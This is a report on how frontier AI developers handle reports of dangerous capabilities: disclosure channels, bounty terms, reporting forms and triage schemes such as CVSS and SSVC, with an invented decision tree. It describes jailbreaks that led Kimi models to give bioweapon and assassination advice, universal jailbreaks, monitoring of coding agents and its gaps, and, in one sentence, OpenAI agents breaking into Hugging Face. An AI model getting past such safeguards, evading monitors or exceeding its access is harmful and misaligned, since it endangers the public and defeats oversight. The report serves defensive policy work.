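# How Frontier AI Developers Staff Teams to Handle Reports of Dangerous Capabilities

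## What a report of a dangerous capability is, and who is meant to handle it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and China's Moonshot AI. Some of the capabilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. Skill at finding flaws in software, for instance, helps both the people who defend a network and those who want to break into it. A developer may learn of such a capability from its own tests, a contractor's tests or a stranger's email. Someone at the company then has to read the claim, judge how urgent it is, find out whether it is true and get it to people who can act on it.

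Such an email might report a finding like the one Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, made in July 2026. It found that it could talk two of Moonshot's Kimi models out of their built-in restrictions (known as jailbreaking). The models then gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. According to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which retells a BBC report, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC had asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot has since begun an internal review and says it welcomes outside scrutiny.

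Mindgard's email to Moonshot called for three kinds of expertise. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* directs a first report to a company's security contact or to its channel for software flaws. Part of the finding did belong there, since Mindgard believed that a compromised Kimi could let hackers run code on the computers behind it. The jailbreak was a matter for whoever trains the model to refuse. Whether the weapons advice was any good is a question for a biologist, and there is no particular reason to expect a biologist to be reading a security inbox. Moonshot eventually replied that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That addresses the jailbreak, though not very well, since Mindgard had just shown a way round the refusals, and it doesn't address the quality of the weapons advice.

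### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could severely harm public safety or security. Writers often call it a dual-use capability when it also has defensive uses. A capability report is a claim, with evidence, that a model has a dangerous capability.

"Severe" is hard to define. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, many of whom volunteered that the existing definitions were too vague. For want of a better definition, the paper borrows from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks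 by finding and exploiting flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. O'Brien and colleagues expected vague definitions to lead some companies to report everything, for fear of liability if they stayed silent, and overwhelm whoever has to read the reports. Other companies might report nothing because they were unsure whether the law protected their reports.

Developers have tried to define dangerous capabilities by setting capability thresholds in their safety policies. A threshold is a level of capability at which the company commits to specified safeguards. To set one, the company describes a threat model, meaning a plausible path from the model to a catastrophe, and states how capable a model would have to be to make that path possible. It then tests its models against that level. METR, an independent evaluator, compared the twelve policies then public in *Common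 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level to users until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level must have safeguards in place during development, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capabilities amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capabilities open routes without precedent. In biology, as METR quotes the policy, High means giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The level therefore depends on uplift, the amount a model adds to what a person could already do, and a model that repeats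 a textbook adds very little.

A threshold narrows the question for the person reading a capability report from whether the model is dangerous to whether the evidence puts it over the threshold. The company may not need proof before it acts. OpenAI had rated earlier models High for cyber capability when it announced in 2026 that it might be facing Critical capability for the first time. The reason it gave was that it "cannot rule out" the higher level.

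Thresholds are a limited guide to handling reports. Companies generally compare them with the results of formal evaluations, so someone has to evaluate the claim in an outsider's email before it can be compared with a threshold. The policies also change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026, and much of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers risk reports and their external review. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

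### Vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse

People often file reports of dangerous capabilities as vulnerabilities, incidents or misuse. A vulnerability is a safeguard that fails or can be made to fail; a jailbreak is the standard example. An incident, as *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it, is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Misuse is something a user does, or tries to do, with the model. A capability is a property of the model, and a model can have it even if every safeguard holds, no one has been harmed and no user has asked the model to use it.

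Virology provides a fairly clear example of a report about capability alone. Researchers including Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested models on difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The researchers sent the results to the major AI companies months before TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* made them widely known in April 2025. They were reporting how much the models knew. No safeguard had broken, so a security team that handles reports by fixing bugs would have had nothing to fix. xAI responded by publishing a risk management framework that promised virology safeguards for future versions of its Grok model.

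In August 2026, OpenAI distinguished between an incident and a capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two separate developments, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After a break-in, the company has to contain the damage and find the cause, whereas the evidence about Astra meant OpenAI had to decide how to continue developing the model.

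*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a clear example of misuse, from a set of cases that Anthropic published because they were unusual. Someone asked Anthropic's Claude to help write a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus and study properties including its transmissibility and ability to evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The finding concerns the person asking, not how well Claude could have done the work, so the natural next steps are to investigate the account and look for others like it.

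The main argument for giving capabilities their own reporting channel is timing. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) argues that incident reports arrive after the event, whereas a capability report may come early enough to prevent it. The industry accepts the distinction, at least on paper. Under a 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, companies share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" as three separate categories (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). The channels open to outsiders still lack a separate category for capabilities. Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems and sorted what each accepts into vulnerabilities, hazards and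 incidents. Of the four that belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three take vulnerabilities and one takes safety incidents, so a virologist with a worrying test result has to use a form meant for another kind of report.

In practice the categories overlap, most often in reports of jailbreaks. A researcher who gets past a safeguard and finds something alarming is making two claims, that the safeguard can fail and that the model has a dangerous capability. One may be true and the other false. The jailbreak may work but produce only information no more useful than what is already in library books. Or the company may block that particular jailbreak and mark the report as resolved, leaving the capability in place for the next person who gets past the safeguards. With Kimi, even blocking the jailbreak may not fully work, because Moonshot publishes the model's weights, the files that anyone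 needs to run it. A fix to Moonshot's own service does not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

A search for users who misuse a model can also become a test of the model's capabilities. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Scientists and defence experts apparently reviewed the exchanges later to judge how accurate and helpful the answers were.

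That second judgement is often the contested one. Scientists shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). In one, Claude gave Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, a recipe for a new toxin that would sterilise rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt it to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that "plausible-sounding text" is far from what someone would need to act. Google's own biologists reviewed Esvelt's conversations with Gemini and found the information public and harmless. The companies may well be right, but settling a disagreement about uplift takes people who know how hard it is to make a pathogen and what is already published.

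### The 2024 proposal

The fullest early account of who should handle such reports is a 2024 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They model their scheme loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the long-standing practice in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before going public. They quote a standard guide to that practice, which describes a finder who keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

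One proposal for handling reports of dangerous AI capabilities has three roles. Finders produce the first evidence, and include the developer's own testers, contracted evaluators, government evaluators and independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably an office of the US government, collects and sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. Defenders are those who can reduce the harm, including the developer, government agencies, firms that rent out computing power and companies that make DNA to order.

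That last list is long because an AI developer depends on others to deal with a dangerous capability, whereas a software maker can usually repair a flawed program itself. The developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot screen orders for synthetic DNA, patch the control systems of a power grid, or stop a rival from training a model with the same ability. The scheme is therefore meant to give other people time to respond. According to the paper, it works only if would-be attackers either do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get hold of a model that has it.

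One of the paper's invented scenarios shows the scheme at its best. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The US cybersecurity agency verifies the result while the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find and patch the flaws. A year later a hostile state builds something similar, but its attacks achieve very little. The scenario depends on the developer finding the capability first, in a model nobody else could use. When Mindgard sent its first email, the model it was writing about was already available for download, so the second condition was not met.

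Four of the seven recommendations are for the US government and three are for developers. The fifth is that developers set up clear policies and intake procedures for independent researchers who report dual-use capabilities. Developers could add an option to existing security forms for flagging a capability rather than a jailbreak, along with a rough indication of what is serious enough to report. They should also "appropriately staff a team to monitor and evaluate reported dangerous capabilities", and that team should have links to the teams that manage the response. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a wholly separate inbox may be a mistake, because the line between jailbreaks and capabilities is blurred. They want whoever evaluates incoming reports to be able to pass capability claims to the right staff, who would validate them and sort them by priority.

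Finally, developers should be open about their response times and how they govern the process. The reasoning is that a finder who knows what to expect is less likely to go straight to the public. Mindgard published 47 days after its first email and says it had received no answer. Its policy is to publish its vulnerability findings in any case, so a prompt reply might have changed only the date and tone.

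This is a sensible description of functions, but it is incomplete as a guide to staffing. The paper estimates the cost of its proposed government office, including a staff of fifteen, and calls for a common standard for sorting reports. It does not say how many people or which specialists the company's own team needs, whom that team should answer to, what evidence should be enough to delay a release, or who decides when the team and the product managers disagree. The word "appropriately" leaves all of these questions open, and only what developers have done since 2024 can show what it means in practice.

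## Where reports come from and how a developer receives them

O'Brien and colleagues planned their government office for 100 to 1,000 capability reports a year and expected most of the early ones to come from five to ten companies, or roughly 10 to 200 a year from each. These figures are budgeting assumptions and cover only what companies would pass on to the government. A developer's own staff have to read many more reports to find the ones worth passing on.

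### Who sends reports

A company's own evaluators produce few reports, but usually the most credible ones. They can test a model before release and without its safeguards, and they can check a surprising result the same day. The difficulty is that the company has a reason not to write things down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite a warning from legal scholars that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". (Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the developers.)

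Automated monitoring covers far more activity than people could read. In March 2026 OpenAI described using one of its models to monitor the coding agents it runs internally. Over five months the system went through tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts for human review, which is about seven a day, or one for every tens of thousands of sessions. The more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes, so someone has to be on duty at night even though there are few alerts a day. The system is designed to catch misbehaviour, so an alert is evidence of a dangerous capability only when the agent has done something nobody knew it could do.

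Employees send in far fewer reports, but these deserve attention because employees know how the model normally behaves. They also come across things in their ordinary work that no one has designed a test for. An employee may report a finding within minutes or not at all, particularly if it would delay a release. Complaints that the company has broken its own policy need a protected channel.

Contracted testers are also credible, because the company chose them and gave them access. Their findings tend to arrive together at the end of a test, which may leave little time before release. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act.

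Reports from governments are probably rare, but a company must respond to them promptly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks. A government institute may know things about weapons that the company's staff do not, and so may be unable to explain its conclusion fully.

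Reports from independent researchers vary most in quality, and these researchers usually start testing late because they have to wait for the model's release. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. The number of reports can also be a problem. By combining simple public techniques, a single researcher found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Reporting each one separately could occupy a small team for weeks, though many of the jailbreaks would presumably have the same cause.

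Users outnumber everyone else, and their individual reports are the hardest to use. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the thumbs-down button in Google's product, they could label an answer as unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it, and they got no acknowledgement. Google might learn something from a thousand such clicks on similar answers, but a single click from a user who has found something serious looks the same as any other.

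### What a usable report contains

O'Brien and colleagues list what a company should put in a capability report to the government:

- the name and address of the developer, and of the evaluator if that is someone else
- the exact identity of the model
- how sensitive the information is
- a full account of the capability tests, their results and who took part
- current and planned safeguards, including plans for responding to an incident
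- the computing power used in training, with the type, number and location of the chips

They would leave out the model's architecture, its training data, and its training and fine-tuning methods. These are trade secrets, and someone who stole them could use them to build a competing system.

The list suits a company writing to a government office but is a poor fit for a virologist writing to a company, because the virologist doesn't know how many chips the company used and the company already does. The virologist's report should still include the model's identity, the sensitivity of the information and the test results. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the version, the location and the route by which the finder reached the model, because people use models such as Claude through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the forms in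 the survey have a field for the model's name but not for these other details. Recipients also want to know whether the finding is already public or soon will be, but only two of the twelve reporting systems, Google's and that of the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, include that question.

A report also needs to compare what the model can do with what existing tools can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw then would have given an attacker something no other tool could, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects it.

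An invented report from an outside laboratory might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finder | University biosecurity group, two named contacts |
| Model | Version number; programming interface, from the UK; extended reasoning switched on |
| Claim | The model can work out why laboratory work with viruses has failed, better than most specialists |
| Evidence | 60 unpublished questions, each asked five times. The model averaged 41 correct; twelve specialists with internet access averaged 25 |
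| Comparison | The company's previous model averaged 22 |
| Safeguards | No jailbreak used. The model refused three questions |
| Not tested | Whether the answers would help a beginner in a real laboratory |
| Known harm | None |
| Sensitivity | Questions and answers withheld; available to a named reviewer over an encrypted channel |
| Who else knows | One other developer, whose model averaged 38. The group plans to publish overall scores in 90 days |
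| Request | Acknowledgement, and the name of someone who can assess virology |

A reader with no background in biology could tell from this that a biologist should review the report and that there are 90 days to find one. The finder keeps the hazardous material until the right person asks for it.

### One intake or two

The argument for a single intake is that finders don't know how a company divides up its work, and shouldn't have to. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that many researchers did not know which applied, or that the channels existed. Their reporting tool, FLARE-AI, accepts every kind of flaw and sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the tool directs the finder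 to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Later questions depend on these answers, and a finder may complete between six and thirty fields.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its two bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that the safety and security teams both triage submissions and that either may handle them. A report sent to the wrong programme should therefore still reach the right team.

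O'Brien and colleagues argue for a narrower channel when they discuss the government office. They worry that a team receiving reports about every kind of AI risk would be flooded, and think a smaller remit would let the office hire the right experts and analyse reports quickly. Confidentiality is another reason for a narrow channel, because a good capability report may itself be dangerous and so fewer people should open it. The rules of a general programme may also be wrong for capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI's safety bounty accepts the hijacking of an agent only if it works at least half the time. This sensibly discards flukes, but the same threshold applied to capability reports would reject a model that can break into a well-defended network one time in twenty, which is dangerous because an attacker can run it twenty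 times.

These are mostly reasons to handle capability reports separately after they arrive, which a company can do with a single form if it includes a question that identifies them. The virologist and someone reporting an ordinary jailbreak would both answer FLARE-AI's three questions with no, yes and no. Adding "Did you have to get past a safeguard?" would distinguish the two reports.

### What developers accept, and how they protect finders

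Anthropic has at least six channels for reports. It restricts its main bounty programme to flaws in infrastructure and code, and promises to acknowledge submissions within three business days. It directs people with jailbreaks and harmful outputs to a separate email address. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already fixed. Anyone can report such a universal jailbreak without joining the bounty, through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page. Anthropic also lists an address for users' safety concerns.

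Anthropic set up the sixth channel, for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, after the government's intervention. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it much better than the biological bounty. Researchers sign no agreement, may tell other affected companies and may publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

For a capability that appears without a jailbreak, the closest fit among the six is the email address for "safety issues, jailbreaks, or similar concerns".

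OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easily found with a search engine. OpenAI may consider flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have specific remedies. The virologist's report would probably not meet the second condition, because it identifies no bug to fix. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its test questions. An agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the reward.

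The other large American developers accept less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from their vulnerability programmes. Longpre and colleagues note, however, that Google does accept three of its four categories of prompt attack. Google says the excluded problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Dangerous capabilities probably do take the kind of work Google describes, but that is a reason to want reports of them sooner.

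Researchers' legal protection mostly depends on whether their work falls within the scope of the developer's programme. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under its main bounty policy, but reserves the "sole determination" of what counts as good faith. That policy excludes jailbreaks, so someone who tests for them can't be sure the promise applies. Testing for dangerous outputs may also breach the company's terms of use, so the people most likely to find a dangerous capability have some of the weakest protection.

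Developers could reduce researchers' legal risk by adopting the ready-made *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for companies including Anthropic. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from terms of use that would interfere with it, and promises not to sue or report the researchers, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues a researcher, the company will, on request, make it known that the research was done in good faith. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests several companies' models needs one from each.

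### Why reports go astray

Longpre and colleagues complained in 2025 that AI reporting systems did not work together, and that summer they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identify five failures: reporting channels are hard to find, their scope is unclear, their forms omit information recipients need, recipients seldom share reports with others, and few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess. Only three of the twelve systems let people report anonymously.

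The failure to share matters most when one method works on several companies' models. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks the finder to send a separate report to each affected company. FLARE-AI lets the finder send one report to as many developers, agencies and databases as they choose, in a format that the recipients' software can process. Longpre and colleagues improved the tool by watching security researchers use it to report real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses.

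Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more concerned with what happens after a report arrives. Companies grade jailbreaks by private criteria, and have an incentive to grade them low because they advertise their models' resistance to attack. Non-disclosure agreements prevent anyone from checking the grades. They write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's public form is an exception, but it covers only biological threats, and Barton-Cooper's own finding was chemical.

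They want companies to publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and keep programmes open all year. Agreements would still keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the problem was fixed or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected companies immediately. Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them and notify everyone affected, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988.

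Both authors have a stake in this, one as a finder whose report went unanswered and the other as head of an organisation that tests models. Their complaints still look well founded, since the public bounty terms match their description. Their remedies are less complete. Keeping a report confidential while the company fixes the problem is reasonable for a jailbreak, but a dangerous capability may have no fix, so someone has to decide how long to keep it confidential and who should be told in the meantime. Publishing grading criteria for jailbreaks would not help the virologist either.

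### Estimating what the channels miss

A company can estimate how many reports it never received if two channels cover the same activity. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose monitoring finds 40 genuine cases in a year and staff independently report 10, including 8 of those 40. Monitoring therefore catches 8 of the 10 cases staff notice, or 80%. If it also catches 80% of all cases, then 40 is 80% of the total, and the total is 40 × 10 / 8 = 50. Together the two channels find 40 + 10 − 8 = 42 different cases, so both miss about 8.

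The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 9 would have given an estimate of about 3 missed cases, and an overlap of 7 would have given about 14.

The larger problem is that the estimate assumes the channels are independent, so a case that staff notice is no more likely than any other to trigger the monitor. Suppose there were 50 more cases on systems that the monitor does not cover and where few employees work, and neither channel found them. The overlap would still be 8 and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 100. Shared blind spots like these always make the estimate too low. It can also be too high, if staff stop reporting things they expect the monitor to catch.

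OpenAI said in March 2026 that its monitor had flagged every case employees reported on their own, and others. In the example, that would make the overlap 10 and the estimate 40, with nothing missed. But employees are likely to notice and report the obvious cases, and a monitor could catch all of those but few of the subtle ones. Even for obvious cases, ten out of ten is weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only three in four would catch all ten about once in 18 tries.

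It is better to have outsiders look directly for gaps in monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week review for METR that found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage as of July 2026.

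## Sorting reports by urgency and subject

Someone has to decide who should investigate each report and how soon. That person may have only a few minutes and doesn't yet know whether the report is true. People may use the capability if a true report waits too long, but investigating every false report immediately would keep the experts who could recognise a true one busy.

Software security teams have faced the same decisions for decades, and they still disagree about how to judge urgency.

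### Scores and decisions

The standard method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and whether the victim has to click on something. Each answer has a fixed numerical value. For a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component, version 3.1 combines the values like this:

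- exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges needed × user involvement
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality loss) × (1 − integrity loss) × (1 − availability loss)]
- score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10

A flaw given the worst answer to every question gets 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, for a score of 9.8. Many flaws get exactly that score. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) imagined a defender with time for only the top 5% (1,919) of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. Flaws tied at 9.8 took 1,678 of those places, so the tie-breaking rule decided which flaws filled most of the list.

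Another problem with CVSS, according to Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, is that nobody has justified its formula, either in theory or with data. The scores are also meant to be accurate only to within half a point. They estimate that a flaw scoring 8.9, which is officially "high", has a 40% chance of really being "critical", the category that starts at 9.0.

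Analysts also disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% changed a severity rating. Most users knew the scores were inconsistent, but 80% still found the system useful.

Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It replaces the score with a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that ends in an action. Different organisations can use different trees, because a company that writes a patch has different choices from a hospital that installs it.

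The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version. The guide from CISA (2022) asks four questions about a flaw:

- Is anyone exploiting it? (No; no, but a method is public; yes)
- Could an attacker automate the attack, from finding targets to breaking in? (No; yes)
- How much control over the software would the attacker gain? (Partial; total)
- How much do essential services depend on the software, and how badly could a compromise hurt people? (Low; medium; high)

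There are 36 possible combinations of answers, and each leads to one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What CISA recommends | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Fix on the normal schedule | 18 |
| Track* | Fix on the normal schedule, but watch more closely for changes | 4 |
| Attend | Involve supervisors and fix sooner than normal | 10 |
| Act | Involve senior leaders and fix as soon as possible | 4 |

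Suppose a flaw in hospital software gives an attacker total control, the attack is easy to automate, and lives depend on the software. If someone has published a way to exploit the flaw but nobody has used it, the outcome is Attend. Once attacks begin, the outcome changes to Act.

O'Brien and colleagues want a common standard of this kind for dangerous AI capabilities. They prefer SSVC because it prescribes actions. They argue that CVSS is subjective and focuses too narrowly on technical severity, leaving out factors such as how widespread a flaw is.

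But SSVC is subjective too. O'Brien and colleagues concede that one person might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000 or more, so a standard would have to define its categories at least roughly. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied CISA's tree to 600 flaws in Microsoft products and found that changing one answer could greatly change the results. When they answered "medium" to the question about services and people, the top three outcomes contained 8, 13 and 37 flaws. When they answered "high", those outcomes together contained more than half of the 600.

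In the same study, CVSS and SSVC agreed about as often as they would by chance. That doesn't show which is wrong, since they measure different things. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) also found strong disagreement among four systems applied to a model of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. It suggests combining the scores, which might rank flaws better, but someone would still have to decide how to respond to each score.

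CISA's tree has two features that make it unsuitable for capability reports without changes. All four combinations that lead to Act require attacks to be under way, whereas the point of reporting a capability is to respond before anyone uses it. The tree also has no "unknown" answer. CISA tells analysts to make the most reasonable assumption from past events, but concedes that this takes reliable historical evidence, which doesn't exist for a capability that no model has had before.

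Spring and colleagues describe their decision trees as hypotheses that need testing. A tree adapted for AI probably needs at least as much testing.

### A tree for capability reports

The tree below is an invented illustration, including its numbers. A sorter starts at question 1 and stops at the first outcome.

| Question | Answer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the claim is true, how much harm could the model help someone do? | Minor: fewer than 10 deaths and less than $100 million in damage | Log |
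| | Serious: anything in between | Question 2 |
| | Catastrophic: at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | Question 2 |
| 2. How much does the model add to the tools people had in 2021? | Little | Log |
| | A lot | Question 3 |
| 3. How strong is the evidence? | A claim with nothing to check | Catastrophic: validate this week. Serious: log and ask for details |
| | A test that others could repeat | Question 4 |
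| | A test that a second team has repeated | Question 4 |
| 4. Who can already use the model? | Only the company's staff | Question 5 |
| | Outsiders, or AI agents with internet access | Catastrophic harm and a repeated test: restrict access before validation. Otherwise: validate today |
| 5. How long until others have the capability? | Six months or more | Validate this week |
| | Less than six months | Validate today |

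For questions 2, 4 and 5, "don't know" counts as the more urgent answer. "Validate today" means that an expert starts today but may finish later.

Suppose an anonymous email claims, without details, that a public model can design a virus deadlier than smallpox. The harm would be catastrophic and nobody knows how much the model would help, so the report reaches question 3. The email contains no evidence to check, so staff validate the claim this week. They might start by asking the sender what they saw and having a biologist spend an hour on the claim. Ignoring the email would be reckless, but if unsupported claims triggered same-day work, anyone could tie up the company's biologists by sending an email. If 50 people send the same claim about the same model, one check covers them all.

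The second report is forty pages long, with recordings of 500 trials. It proves beyond reasonable doubt that the model can remove the copy protection from old video games. The harm is minor, so the sorter logs the report at question 1 without considering the evidence. Severity comes first because a thorough report is pleasant to read and easy to confirm, and a tired sorter could easily give it the attention that the vague email needs.

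The third report is the virologist's hypothetical one from the previous section, about a public model that beat specialists at explaining failed experiments. Such help could contribute to a catastrophe and goes far beyond what software offered in 2021. The biosecurity group will show its test questions to a named reviewer, so others can repeat the test. Because outsiders can already use the model, the outcome is to validate today. If a second laboratory had already repeated the result, the company would restrict access before validating the result itself, perhaps by limiting detailed virology answers to vetted customers.

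Restricting access before validation will sometimes inconvenience honest researchers over a false alarm, so the tree allows it only where the harm would be catastrophic and two teams agree. A restriction would do little for Kimi because its weights are public.

Question 5 comes last because it matters mainly for models that nobody outside the developer can use yet. If a rival will have the same capability in three months, keeping the model private gives defenders only three months, so they need to know quickly whether the threat is real. A few days' delay does less damage if the capability is years ahead of everyone else's.

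This tree also has sharp cutoffs. It gives different results for nine expected deaths and for ten, and two sorters may well disagree about which number to expect. A developer could measure this inconsistency as Wunder and colleagues did, by having several people sort the same old reports and then sort them again months later.

### Who should look

The people who sort reports need to recognize a report's subject, but they don't need to be experts in it. O'Brien and colleagues want their proposed government office to employ people who can at least tell a biological evaluation from a cyber one. The office would then send each report to a standing group of agencies, so that nobody has to choose the right agency each time. A company could similarly send reports to a list of people for each subject, as long as one named person on the list has to answer, since otherwise everyone may assume that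 someone else has.

Some reports need several specialists. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, outside researchers find that an AI tool can design dangerous proteins that don't resemble those of any known pathogen. DNA suppliers screen orders largely by looking for such resemblances, so the designs might get through. A virologist can judge whether the proteins would work, and someone who knows the screening software can judge whether suppliers would miss them. Both specialists should get the report at the same time, because the finding is much less alarming if the proteins wouldn't work or suppliers would catch them.

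Nuclear reports carry an unusual legal risk because a model might work out classified information. O'Brien and colleagues warn that receiving or mishandling nuclear secrets can be a crime in the United States, though how the law applies to a model's output is unsettled. A sorter who suspects that a report contains classified information should stop reading and call a lawyer, and should not forward the file to colleagues.

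Some reports fit no expert's field. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running, which no existing agency is responsible for. They propose that the government office track such risks itself until it finds a better owner. The equivalent rule for a company is that the reports team keeps any report it can't place. The team may not be well qualified to judge the report, but without the rule it can circulate among departments that each have a good reason to decline it.

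Other reports get lost because they look unimportant. Several experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues warned that small improvements can add up to a danger that can't be seen in any single report. Suppose the virologist's test is repeated on each new version of a model. The first version gets 22 questions right, and each later version gets four more than the last. No report describes a large gain, but the sixth version gets 42 right. A sorter who compared each version only with the one before would only log these reports.

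Comparing a model with rivals' models causes the same problem. In the virologist's report, this developer's model scored 41 and another developer's scored 38. If "existing tools" included the other model, this one would add only three correct answers, and the sorter would log the report. The other developer could reason the same way about its own model, and neither would investigate.

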